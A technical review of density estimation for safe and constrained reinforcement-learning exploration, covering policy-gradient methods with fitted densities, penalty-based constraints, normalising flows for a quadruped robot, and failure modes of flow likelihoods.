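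The method's exploration reward is $-\log\hat p(s,a)$ plus a constant, where $\hat p(s,a)$ is the estimated density of a state-action pair. If the density model were a single Gaussian, the reward five standard deviations from its centre would be 12.5 higher than at the centre. If the true density fell off more slowly, the agent would receive too large a reward for going there.

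## Maximum-likelihood estimates for constrained exploration

The density loss can train any family of densities, not only Gaussian mixtures. Barakat and colleagues use it in PG-OMA, a policy-gradient method, which changes a policy in small steps to raise its objective. PG-OMA replaces visit counts with a fitted density, so it can handle objectives such as an even spread of visits when there are too many states to count. It has no separate mechanism for safety limits, but Wolf and colleagues later combined its estimator with a penalty for violating them.

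### From a fitted density to a reward

An ordinary policy gradient needs a reward for every state-action pair the agent visits. When the objective is a function $F$ of the density $p$, PG-OMA uses the slope $\partial F/\partial p(s,a)$ as the reward. This is the rate at which the objective would rise if the policy visited the pair slightly more often. For entropy the slope is $-\log p(s,a) - 1$, so rare pairs earn more. The slope changes with the policy, so the program repeats four steps:

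1. Run the current policy and collect independent samples of the states it visits.
2. Fit a state density $\hat d(s)$ by minimising the density loss, and multiply it by $\pi(a|s)$.
3. Run the policy again and compute the slope at each visited pair.
4. Treat the slopes as rewards and take one policy-gradient step.

For discrete states, Barakat and colleagues suggest a softmax model,

$$\hat d(s) = \frac{\exp(\psi_\omega(s))}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\psi_\omega(s'))},$$

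where $\psi_\omega$ can be a neural network with parameters $\omega$. The sum runs over every state, which is expensive in a large space. As a shortcut, they propose summing only over the states in the batch, or giving unseen states a low placeholder value. With the first shortcut, an unseen state has an estimated density of zero, exactly as in a count. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately would then simply reproduce the visit frequencies, so any advantage over counting has to come from the network's tendency to treat similar states alike.

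### Fitted densities against counts

Barakat and colleagues tested PG-OMA on a 10 by 10 grid with a 6 by 6 block of lava in the middle. Agents start in the corners and must reach the opposite corners. Because they earn a reward only at the goal, they also learn from demonstrations, through a penalty in the objective on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their density and the demonstrator's. The baseline counts visits over 100 runs per update. Counting did fairly well with 100 states, but PG-OMA did much better with 1,000 and 10,000. PG-OMA also worked when the demonstrations earned only about half the optimal return.

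It is not clear what these state counts refer to. The appendix describes scenarios with one, three and four agents, and three agents on 100 squares already have a million joint positions.

The continuous tests were less informative about density estimation. In a navigation task with several agents, the baseline divided position and velocity into 20 bins per coordinate and ignored everything else the agents observed. A buffer of 1,024 steps can fill at most 0.64% of the resulting 160,000 cells. PG-OMA learned a better policy, but almost any smoothing would probably have improved on such a sparse table. In the other task, a battle of three units against four in the video game StarCraft II, counting was intractable, so there was no baseline to compare with PG-OMA.

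All these tests measure how well the agents perform, not how accurate the densities are. The appendix also lists a discriminator, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Such networks usually learn to tell two data sets apart, which gives a ratio of densities rather than a density. A ratio is enough for imitating a demonstrator but not for checking a density cap. The paper doesn't explain how the discriminator is used with the fitted density.

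### Likelihood or squared error

An earlier method, in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, fitted the density by regression, minimising the squared difference between the model and the true density, averaged over the distribution of starting states. Barakat and colleagues point out that if a robot always starts in the same place, this loss measures the error only there. Regression can also produce probabilities that are negative or do not add up to 1.

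Their main objection concerns large state spaces. Suppose the true density is uniform over $N$ states, and a model gives half the states 1.5 times their true density and the other half 0.5 times. The model misplaces a quarter of the probability. Its average squared error is $0.25/N^2$, which is 0.000025 for 100 states but only 0.0000000025 for 10,000. The KL divergence is 0.144 in both cases, so the density loss penalises the mistake equally at either size.

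Barakat and colleagues use a more extreme version, in which the model gives half the states a density of zero. They conclude that regression could not detect the difference in a large space even with infinite data. This conclusion is too strong, because the true density still minimises the squared error. In practice, though, when all the density values are tiny, a small squared error is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

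Maximum likelihood also penalises errors on rare states only weakly. If a hazard has a density of 0.002 and the model gives it a tenth of that, scaling up all other states in proportion, the density loss rises by only 0.0028, which a slightly better fit to common states could outweigh.

### The error bound

The accuracy guarantee for maximum likelihood uses the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true densities. It ranges from 0 to 2. For a model with $m$ parameters and $n$ independent samples, Barakat and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

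$$\sum_{s,a}|\hat p(s,a) - p(s,a)| \;\le\; 6\sqrt{\frac{12\,m\,\log\left(2\lceil B_\omega B_L n\rceil/\delta\right)}{n}}.$$

The constant $B_\omega$ is the largest absolute value a parameter may take, and $B_L$ limits how sensitive the density can be to changes in the parameters. The number of states doesn't appear as a separate factor, so a compact model could in principle cover a very large state space.

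The proof assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true density exactly. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true density, some error remains however much data the program collects.

Take 100 parameters, a target error of 0.1, $\delta = 0.05$ and both constants equal to 1. The bound then requires

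$$n \ge 4{,}320{,}000\,\log(40n),$$

or about 95 million samples. Barakat and colleagues take each independent sample from a separate, randomly ended run. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a run visits 100 states on average, so a single density estimate would take about 9.5 billion steps. The program would need a new one after every policy update.

Much of this sample requirement comes from the final simplification in the proof. An intermediate inequality gives the same accuracy with fewer than 2 million samples. Even that is pessimistic for simple models. A table with 100 entries reaches an error of 0.1 with the same confidence after about 15,500 samples. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the data requirement grows than to its size. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many samples, and doubling the number of parameters takes about twice as many.

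### What the bound gives a safety limit

The estimated and true densities both add up to 1, so the total overestimate equals the total underestimate. The estimated probability of any region can therefore be wrong by at most half the L1 error. If the L1 error is 0.1 and the estimate for the lava is 0.03, the true share of visits is at most 0.08, so a cap of 0.1 on the whole lava area would hold. The guarantee covers all regions at once, so a program can check thousands of such caps without collecting more data.

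Average costs work the same way. If each visit costs between 0 and 10, the estimated average is within 0.5 of the truth.

The bound is of little use for tight caps. With a cap of 0.01 on a region, an uncertainty of 0.05 is five times the cap. Under the bound, reducing the uncertainty to 0.001 would require about 330 billion samples.

The density of a single rare state is even harder to estimate. In a discrete space, the state is its own region, so the same uncertainty of 0.05 applies. If the state's true density is 0.002, that uncertainty is 25 times the density.

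In a continuous space, the bound doesn't limit the error at a point. Suppose a motor spends 5% of its time within a temperature range 0.001 wide, so the density there is about 50. A model that misses this peak and spreads the 5% elsewhere has an L1 error of just 0.1, but its density estimate at the peak would be near zero, so it would miss a violation of any reasonable cap. The kernel guarantee of Brogat-Motte and colleagues, which bounds the error at every state, would rule this out.

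Familiarity floors have the opposite problem. A model with an L1 error of 0.1 can place 5% of its probability in a region with no data. If that region is 0.1 wide, its estimated density is 0.5, so a floor of 0.4 would let the agent enter it.

### Fitting states alone or states with actions

PG-OMA fits only $d(s)$ and multiplies it by the policy, which the program already knows. The multiplication adds no L1 error, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1:

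$$\sum_{s,a}\left|\hat d(s)\,\pi(a|s) - d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\right| = \sum_s|\hat d(s) - d(s)|.$$

Fitting $p(s,a)$ jointly would mean estimating the policy again from samples. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, a joint table has 399 free entries, compared with 99 for a table over states alone. For 16 Gaussians with full covariances, adding two action variables to two state variables raises the number of parameters from 95 to 239. The joint density is especially hard to fit when the policy is almost deterministic, because all the actions then lie close to a surface, often a curved one, that a few Gaussians can't approximate well.

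The factorised estimate is therefore the better choice for a cap on the current policy, provided the state samples also come from that policy. It can be dangerous for a familiarity floor. Suppose the charging bay makes up 30% of a robot's stored states, but the old policies always chose to stay there, so the pair "in the bay, move" never occurs in the data. If the current policy moves with probability 0.5 in the bay, the factorised estimate gives this pair a density of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and it would count as familiar under a floor of 0.1. Fitting the pairs jointly avoids this, as does multiplying the stored state density by a model of the old policies' actions.

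### A penalty instead of a multiplier

Wolf and colleagues write the limits on their exploring agent as $R(p) \le 0$, where $R$ is a convex function of the density. A density cap fits this form too. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP) subtracts the squared violation from the entropy $H(p)$ of the agent's visits:

$$H(p) - \beta\,\max(0,\,R(p))^2.$$

The designer chooses the penalty parameter $\beta$ in advance. When a region's probability is capped, $R$ is that probability minus the cap, and each visit to the region incurs a penalty of $2\beta$ times the excess. With $\beta = 100$ and an excess of 0.02, for example, the penalty is 4 per visit.

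A multiplier builds up over many updates, but this penalty depends only on the current estimate. It vanishes as soon as the estimate falls to the cap, so the final policy usually settles slightly above the cap. If a penalty of 2 is needed to hold the agent back, the excess at $\beta = 100$ is $2/200 = 0.01$. A designer could compensate by lowering the cap by that amount. A single density fit that wrongly puts the region below its cap also removes the entire penalty for that update, whereas a multiplier would fall only a little.

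Wolf and colleagues prove that in finite state spaces the last policy nearly achieves the best entropy and nearly satisfies the safety limit. Guarantees for earlier methods covered only averages over training. A policy whose share of visits to a hazard alternates between 5% and 15% meets a 10% cap on average, but would be unsafe to deploy in its 15% phase. However, with the stronger guarantee, halving the permitted error takes about 64 times as many runs.

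In a grid world with four holes, the program counted visits and limited the average cost to at most zero. Each visit to a hole had a cost of 50 and each visit to any other square a cost of -0.001, so only about 2 visits in 100,000 could be to a hole. In the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92% of the policies saved by PGP had an average cost of at most 0.01. For an older method with a multiplier, the figure was 51%, because its average cost kept swinging above and below the limit. Raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 100 hardly changed PGP's final entropy but increased the time to converge from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000.

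### Two continuous tasks

Wolf and colleagues call reliable density estimation the main bottleneck in continuous spaces. They fit a mixture of 16 Gaussians to the states and multiply it by the policy, as in PG-OMA. After each policy update, their program trains the mixture for 200 gradient steps on batches of 512. Their settings limit a width parameter, presumably the logarithm of the standard deviation, to between -5 and 2. The narrowest possible Gaussian would then have a standard deviation of about 0.007, which would prevent a component from collapsing onto one sample.

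The program collects at most 16,384 transitions per update, or about 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. With four state variables, the mixture has at least 143 parameters. Even if all the transitions were independent and both constants were 1, the bound of Barakat and colleagues would allow an L1 error of about 7, although the error can never exceed 2. The experiments therefore have no useful accuracy guarantee. Their 3,000 updates use at most 49 million transitions in total, about half the number the bound requires for one estimate with 100 parameters.

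In the PointMass task, an agent steers a point around a flat area. Wolf and colleagues trained a reference policy that heads for the centre, and fitted a second mixture to the states it visited. They then maximised entropy while capping the KL divergence from the reference at 2, 20 or 200. With higher caps, the agent covered the area more evenly.

This limit depends directly on the density estimates. It consists of a part for states and a part for actions:

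$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}] = \mathrm{KL}[d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}}] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\right].$$

Both policies are known, so only the first part contains errors from the mixtures. If that part accounted for most of a budget of 200, the agent would typically be about 20 standard deviations from the nearest Gaussian in the reference mixture. At that distance the estimate reflects the shape of a Gaussian tail rather than any data, so the larger budgets probably have little meaning as measures of familiarity. Even a small budget can't replace a familiarity floor, because it limits only an average. An agent could make 1% of its visits to places where the log density ratio is 200 and add only about 2 to the divergence.

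In SafeCartpole, a pole hangs from a cart on a track. To explore all angles and speeds, the agent has to swing the pole up while keeping the cart within 2 units of the centre. The table gives the share of saved policies from the last 500 rounds, over five random seeds, that met each criterion.

| Method | Pole up for more than 1 step | Pole up for more than 60 steps | Violation at most 0.1 | Violation at most 0.01 |
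|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 87.2% | 86.1% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Multiplier method | 59.5% | 41.6% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

Both methods used the same density model and the same amount of data, so the difference comes from how they enforce the limit. The limit applies to an average cost, the distance by which the cart leaves the permitted range, so the mixture is needed only to estimate the entropy. The SafeCartpole results are therefore good evidence for the penalty method, but they don't show that a fitted density can be used to enforce a cap.

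The appendix describes multiplying the cost of each visited pair by its estimated density, which could weaken the limit. If the pairs come straight from the agent's own runs, common states already appear more often, so the weighting would count their frequency twice. For example, if 1% of visits lie outside the permitted range, at a tenth of the density found elsewhere, they would count as about 0.1% after the weighting. A plain discounted average of the costs would avoid the problem.

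The discount also gives late violations little weight. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ half of the weight falls on the first 0.7 seconds of a ten-second episode. If a cart stayed outside its range for the whole second half of the episode, the discounted share of violations would be only 0.7%. Wolf and colleagues mention a tiny violation at the end of the episode, where the discounted limit is weakest. A higher discount factor or an undiscounted limit would suit this task better.

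### Densities from average features

Lin and colleagues avoid fitting a full density model. They assume that known features describe how the environment moves from one state to the next:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s').$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are lists of known features, and $M$ is an unknown matrix. Averaging both sides over the pairs that the policy visits at step $h-1$ gives the state density at step $h$:

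$$d_h(s) = \omega_{h-1}^\top M\,\psi(s), \qquad \omega_{h-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\right].$$

The program therefore has to estimate only $M$ and the average features $\omega$. For the warehouse robot, let $\phi$ be $(1,0)$ for a state-action pair that leads to the aisle and $(0,1)$ for one that leads to the bay. The robot starts in the aisle and moves to the bay with probability 0.25, so the average features at the first step are $(0.75, 0.25)$ and the density of the bay at the second step is 0.25.

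The savings are larger in bigger environments. With 10,000 states and 20 features of each kind, $M$ has 400 entries, which are the same for every policy and every step. Each step adds only 20 averages, whereas a table would need 9,999 probabilities. The program can compute these averages from fresh runs or estimate them from a replay buffer with the backward regression described earlier.

Lin and colleagues limit state densities by subtracting a penalty for violations, with strength $\beta$, from the objective. They use episodes of fixed length and a separate density for each step, so a cap can apply to a particular step. A cap on the discounted density would need a weighted sum over the steps. For a squared penalty, the constants that describe the objective's steepness and curvature both grow in proportion to $\beta$. Once the penalty dominates, doubling $\beta$ multiplies the number of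 runs required by the guarantee by 4 for reused data and by 16 for fresh data.

The guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random, so some of them may still violate a cap. For a safety limit, this is weaker than Wolf and colleagues' guarantee, which covers the final policy.

Lin and colleagues also cover environments where $\psi$ is unknown. The program then estimates a separate list of coefficients for every state that appears as a next state in the buffer. After the first step, which uses the known starting distribution, states that never appear as a next state get a density of exactly zero. A cap on a state the agent has never reached will therefore look satisfied, as it does with counting. But the analysis bounds the error at every state, whereas an L1 bound isn't useful for individual rare states. A program could therefore tighten the cap by the error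 bound, as with the kernel guarantee, provided the bound is smaller than the cap. The bound also requires features that describe the transitions exactly, and the designer has to supply them before learning begins.

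## Normalising flows for robot exploration

A normalising flow is a neural network that reshapes the stored states into a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of a state then follows from how much the network stretches the space around it. A flow doesn't need enough components to follow the shape of the data, as a Gaussian mixture does, or features designed in advance, as the method of Lin and colleagues does. Robotics researchers use flows to find movements that a robot has rarely tried. Their exploration systems impose no density limits, but a program that imposed them would face the same estimation errors.

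### From a Gaussian to a density

Let $f$ be an invertible map from states to the base space, and let $p_0$ be the density of the simple distribution there. The flow's estimate is

$$\log \hat d(s) = \log p_0(f(s)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right|.$$

The Jacobian $\partial f/\partial s$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output of $f$ with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a small volume around $s$. A small region and its image under $f$ contain the same probability, so the density at $s$ is the base density at $f(s)$ times this factor.

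Suppose $f(s) = (s-60)/4$ maps motor temperatures to a standard Gaussian. At 62 degrees $f$ equals 0.5, where the Gaussian has a density of 0.352. One degree covers a quarter of a unit in the base space, so the estimated density is $0.352/4 = 0.088$ per degree. This flow is a Gaussian with mean 60 and standard deviation 4. A curved $f$ can produce other shapes, because a steep slope raises the density and a shallow slope lowers it.

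### Coupling layers

With $D$ state variables the Jacobian has $D^2$ entries, and computing a general determinant takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. Coupling layers make it much cheaper. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, use a layer that splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It copies the first half and shifts and rescales the second:

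$$x_1' = x_1, \qquad x_2' = \left(x_2 + u(x_1)\right)e^{-v(x_1)}.$$

Neural networks compute the shift $u$ and the log scale $v$ from $x_1$ alone. Since $x_1'$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, the Jacobian is triangular:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ * & \mathrm{diag}\left(e^{-v(x_1)}\right)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \log|\det J| = -\sum_j v_j(x_1).$$

The starred block contains the complicated derivatives of the networks, but it doesn't affect the determinant. The networks don't have to be invertible either. To undo the layer, the program reads off $x_1$, recomputes $u$ and $v$, and sets $x_2 = x_2'e^{v} - u$.

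For example, a robot moves forwards at 1.0 metres per second and sideways at 0.4, and the networks return $u = -0.2$ and $v = -0.5$. The layer maps the sideways speed to $0.2\,e^{0.5} = 0.33$, and the log determinant is 0.5. The two-dimensional Gaussian has a log density of -2.39 at (1.0, 0.33), so the estimated density is $e^{-2.39+0.5} = 0.15$.

One coupling layer changes only half the coordinates, so a flow stacks several and varies which half they change. Between coupling layers, Ghugare and Eysenbach insert an invertible matrix that mixes all the coordinates. They build it from a fixed permutation and two triangular matrices, so its determinant is also easy to compute. They also add layer normalisation, a standard way to keep signals inside a network at a stable size.

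In tests where the flow selected a robot's actions, removing the mixing matrix cut the score from 0.42 to 0.04 on one manipulation task and from 0.80 to 0 on another. Without layer normalisation, the scores were 0.30 and 0. These scores measure task success, so they are only indirect evidence about density estimates.

### One training step

A flow minimises the same density loss as the other maximum-likelihood models. Each step has four parts:

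1. Draw a batch of states from the buffer and, in many systems, add a little random noise.
2. Pass each state through all the layers and add up the log determinants.
3. Average $-\log p_0(f(s)) - \log|\det J|$ over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of this average and adjust the networks.

For a one-dimensional flow $f(s) = (s-m)e^{-v}$, the loss is $\tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\overline{f^2} + v$, where the bar means the batch average. The temperature flow above has $m = 60$ and $e^v = 4$. It maps a batch of 60, 62 and 70 degrees to 0, 0.5 and 2.5, which gives a loss of 3.39. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $1 - \overline{f^2} = -1.17$, and the derivative with respect to $m$ is -0.25. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the mean to 60.025 and increases the standard deviation to 4.50, which lowers the loss to 3.27.

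The two terms of the loss work against each other. The first would be lowest if the flow mapped every state to the centre of the Gaussian, but that would require shrinking all distances, which the determinant term penalises.

### A quadruped that looks for rare movements

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiajun Hu and colleagues, describes FB-MEBE, an exploration system for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The system trains a family of policies without a task reward, and each policy is selected by a vector of 50 numbers. A network can turn a target state into the vector of a policy that should reach it. When a user later supplies a reward function, the system computes the matching vector from stored states and runs that policy without further training.

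This only works for movements that the buffer covers. When the program picked vectors at random, the buffer contained few fast movements. A penalty on sliding feet and abrupt actions made the gait more natural but further narrowed the range of movements in the buffer. Hu and colleagues suspect that the penalty favours standing still.

FB-MEBE keeps the penalty but directs the robot towards rare states. It refits a flow every 1,000 steps and draws candidate states from the buffer. It then chooses each target with a probability proportional to

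$$\left(\hat d(s) + \epsilon\right)^{-\beta}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1,\ \beta = 2.$$

A candidate with an estimated density of 0.1 is about 30 times as likely to become a target as one with a density of 1. The constant $\epsilon$ caps each candidate's weight at 100, however low its estimated density. Targets chosen this way make up 80% of the exploration, and random vectors make up the other 20%.

Rare states also appear less often among the candidates. If the candidates are drawn uniformly from the buffer and the density estimates are accurate, the density of targets is proportional to $\hat d/(\hat d+0.1)^2$, which is highest at $\hat d = 0.1$. Regions where $\hat d = 1$ and regions where $\hat d = 0.01$ receive the same number of targets per unit of area, about a third of that maximum. The system therefore concentrates on moderately rare movements rather than the rarest ones.

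The flow models only a small part of the robot's state. For walking, it uses the forward and sideways velocity. For tilting the body, it uses the three components of gravity's direction relative to the robot. Hu and colleagues say the method could use the full state, but that density estimates become less accurate in high dimensions.

In *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Schroecker and Isbell (2020) note that a flow's errors multiply across coordinates. An error of 10% per coordinate, always in the same direction, compounds to 21% over two coordinates and to a factor of 73 over 45. They average the log density over the coordinates instead of summing it. This keeps the states ranked in the same order but shrinks a thousandfold difference over 45 coordinates to 17%, so the result is no longer a density that a program could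 compare with a cap.

### Why a flow, and why real states

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a flow. First, a kernel density estimator compares every candidate with every stored sample, while a flow needs only one pass through the network per candidate. Second, the other alternatives produce only surrogate scores. Random network distillation, for example, trains one network to copy another with fixed random weights and treats a large copying error as a sign of novelty, but that error does not measure probability.

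The second reason is stronger for a density limit, because the limit needs actual density values. The saving in computation may be modest here. The flow has ten coupling layers with 64 hidden units, and the listed buffer size is 10,000 goals. Summing 10,000 simple kernels in two dimensions isn't obviously slower than running ten small networks. Hu and colleagues report no experiment that replaces the flow with a kernel estimator, so their results don't show that the flow was necessary.

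They draw the candidates from the buffer instead of generating them with the flow, and say that this makes training more stable. It also means that every candidate is a state the robot has reached. A flow can generate physically impossible states, and a rule that favours low density would pick many of them.

Ghugare and Eysenbach also draw goals from the buffer, but their program samples 1,024 at a time and sends the agent to the one with the lowest density. Suppose a flow wrongly assigns almost no density to one stored goal in 1,000. About 64% of the batches of 1,024 would then contain such a goal, and the program would choose it. Under FB-MEBE's rule, if all other candidates had a density of 1, these goals would make up only about 11% of the density-based targets. In both cases the mistake does little harm, because the agent revisits a familiar place.

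### Results in simulation and on the robot

The simulated tests covered 17 velocity tasks, with five random seeds. FB-MEBE had the highest average return of the methods that trained without task rewards, and its advantage was largest at high speeds. On tilting tasks, it roughly matched the best alternative, doing better at large angles and worse at small ones, which random exploration already covers well. Its policies also produced the most varied movements on both sets of tasks.

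A version with $\beta = 0$, which chooses stored states uniformly, separates the effect of the density estimate from the effect of aiming at reachable states. Variety and return both rose with $\beta$ on the velocity tasks, but the uniform version learned faster on the tilting tasks. The density estimate therefore helped with walking but wasn't clearly useful for tilting.

Hu and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Go2 without further training. The robot followed joystick commands for speed, tilt and body height. It could also follow several at once, for example walking forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees. The researchers describe the movements as stable and natural but give no numerical scores for the hardware tests.

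Low density alone doesn't make a state worth exploring. A falling robot can briefly reach high speeds, which look like valuable rare data. For the walking tasks, the program therefore discards states in which the body pitches or rolls by more than 21.5 degrees. This filter doesn't use the flow.

Ghugare and Eysenbach tested their exploration method on a simulated four-legged robot in three mazes. The method outperformed two other ways of choosing stored goals and, averaged over the mazes, reached a higher final success rate than a method that was given the test goals in advance. The flow estimated both the density of goals and the value function, so the success doesn't come from the density alone.

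### When unfamiliar states get a high density

A 2018 result on images weakened confidence in flows as detectors of unfamiliar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow assigned a higher density to the house numbers, which took 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images (fewer bits mean a higher density). Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The problem remained when they fixed the determinant to be the same for every image, so the volume term alone could not explain it.

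Even a perfect density model can have this problem. For familiar data from a distribution $P$ and unfamiliar data from $Q$, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log \hat d\,] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log \hat d\,] = \mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,\hat d\,] - \mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,\hat d\,] + H(Q) - H(P).$$

If the unfamiliar data vary much less than the familiar data, $H(Q) - H(P)$ is strongly negative and can outweigh the rest.

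The Go2's policy receives 45 numbers. Suppose that in the buffer these are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The state in which all 45 are zero then has about 6 billion times the density of a typical stored state, yet almost all stored states are far from it, typically 6.7 units away. A familiarity floor would accept this state although the agent has never been near it. With only two numbers, 39% of stored states would lie within one unit of the all-zero state, so the state with the highest density would be familiar.

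Results on tabular data support the idea that dimension matters. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on 47 data sets, most with fewer than 100 variables. The chance that a normal sample got a higher density than an anomaly averaged 0.86, the best result among 14 methods, and fell below 0.5 on only one data set.

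They conclude that the reversal is rare in such data, which is encouraging for a flow on two velocities. But their definition counts a failure only if most rival methods do clearly better, so it leaves out cases where most detectors do badly, which are no safer for a robot. With an average score of 0.86, about one anomaly in seven still outranks the normal sample it is paired with, and on five data sets the score was below 0.6.

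Reducing the dimension doesn't always solve the problem. Kim and colleagues compressed images to 30 components and trained a flow on CIFAR-100, another set of photographs. The flow ranked CIFAR-100 images above images of house numbers in 35% of pairs, up from 8% with 1,024 components but still below the 50% expected by chance.

One remedy is a typicality test, which rejects states with unusually high or unusually low density. In the 45-number example, the log density at the centre is 22.5 above the average for stored states. The standard deviation of the stored states' log densities is 4.7, so the test would reject the centre. On the tabular data, however, the plain density threshold worked better. Other remedies compare the density with that of a second, more general model, or correct for how simple the input is.

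Kim and Yoon add noise to each test image before computing its density, with more noise for images that resemble the training data less, as measured by a separate pretrained network. This corrected the ranking on their image tests, but so did a version in which the flow received only the noise. The information about familiarity therefore came from the resemblance score, and the flow's density added little. For a familiarity floor, thresholding the resemblance score directly might be simpler.

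In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in newer flows for speech synthesis, which move each point along a learned velocity field instead of through separate layers. Measures of the flow's local behaviour detected mispronounced sounds better than its likelihood did.

A density cap is less vulnerable to this failure. An accurate density is the right quantity to compare with the cap, whether or not the state is familiar. An overestimate by the flow usually causes a false alarm.

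### Bridges between separate regions

A flow can bend and stretch the base distribution but can't split it into separate pieces. The robot in the mixture example spends half its time around position 0.2 and half around 0.8, and the true density halfway between them is about 0.0000001. The middle of the base Gaussian has a density of 0.4, so $f$ would need a slope of about 0.0000003 there. If the trained network can't go below a slope of 0.01, its estimate at the midpoint is 0.004, more than 30,000 times too high. With a familiarity floor of 0.001, the robot could then enter a place it has never visited. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes a physical version of this problem, in which the false density connecting two regions covers states that the laws of physics forbid.

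A bridge between peaks barely raises the density loss. If 1% of the probability lies on the bridge and the rest of the model is accurate, the loss rises by only 0.01. Baruah (2025), in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, fitted flows to a distribution with three separate peaks. Thin bridges joined the peaks when the base was a single Gaussian. Changing the base to three Gaussians almost removed them and reduced the KL divergence from 0.036 to 0.012. The final training losses were almost identical, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the difference.

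A base of two Gaussians also reduced the KL divergence, but by another measure the flow's samples were further from the true distribution than with a single Gaussian. A mixture base therefore brings back the problem of choosing the number of components, which is harder for a replay buffer because its regions appear and merge as the policy changes.

*Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) recommends continuous flows as more expressive than flows made of separate layers. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* reports that continuous flows also model separate peaks poorly, because they are still smooth invertible maps. Both can be right, because a more flexible flow can make the bridge between peaks thinner, but no smooth invertible map can remove it completely.

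A bridge is mostly harmless for a density cap, because it adds density where the robot never goes and takes a small share from the places it visits. A 1% loss there would hide only violations that barely exceed the cap.

### States that lie on a surface

The gravity vector in the tilting tasks always has the same length, so its three components lie on a sphere. Because the sphere's surface has no volume, a flow in three dimensions can lower its loss without limit by concentrating its density ever closer to the surface. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the density along the surface is right. *Learning Geometry and Topology via Multi-Chart Flows* (2025) also warns that a model can have a good likelihood and still fit poorly.

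Suppose the robot's orientations cover a unit sphere evenly, and the flow spreads them perpendicular to the surface with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The density on the surface is then about 320. An orientation visited a thousandth as often would still have a density of 0.32 and pass a familiarity floor of 0.1. If the limit is a density cap, the inflated values cause false alarms.

The most common remedy is to add noise to the training data. *From Core to Detail* (2026) adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every training step. The flow then fits what is in effect a kernel density estimate with that bandwidth, so the density it fits has a finite maximum. Ghugare and Eysenbach use the same amount of noise for exploration. In one of their tasks, where a flow had to imitate actions, training without noise produced invalid numbers and failed. A noise level of 0.03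 gave the best score, 0.87, and raising it to 0.5 lowered the score to 0.77.

FB-MEBE has some protection against infinite densities. If its scale networks output log scales between -1 and 1, as their settings suggest, ten layers on two velocities can't produce a density above about 3,500, though that is still far too high to be meaningful. Its simulator also adds errors of up to 0.05 to each observed component of gravity, which would spread the data off the sphere's surface if the flow trains on those observations.

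Noise flattens narrow peaks as a wide kernel does, and can hide a violated cap. A noise level of 0.05 would lower the motor's hot peak from 2.0 to 0.39. Halving the noise on the sphere doubles the estimated density, as with the pendulum's kernel.

When the geometry is known, it is better to avoid the extra dimension. The program could describe the tilt with two angles if it handles the wrap-around and the change of units. For unknown surfaces, *Marginal Flow* (2025) proposes a model that can learn a density on a lower-dimensional curve, though its demonstration is a toy problem with 1,500 points.

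### Lag and forgetting

FB-MEBE trains 2,048 simulated robots in parallel. If the 1,000 steps between two refits are control steps, the robots add about 2 million transitions between refits, half the buffer's capacity. This delay matters little for exploration, since a state that was rare at the last refit is probably still worth visiting. Under a density cap, however, if the policy began to enter a forbidden region, the density estimate would not reflect this until the next refit. Even then, older data would make up about half of a uniform draw from the buffer, so the estimate would understate the violation.

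Schroecker and Isbell fit their flow to a separate buffer, which held 50,000 transitions in their robot arm tasks, compared with 1.5 million in the main buffer. They found that reweighting old data to match the current policy made training unstable. But *SEMDICE* (2025) does reweight old data, to spread out the current policy's visits rather than the contents of the buffer. It can find the best policy for this even from a random policy's data. A flow could use the same kind of weights in its density loss.

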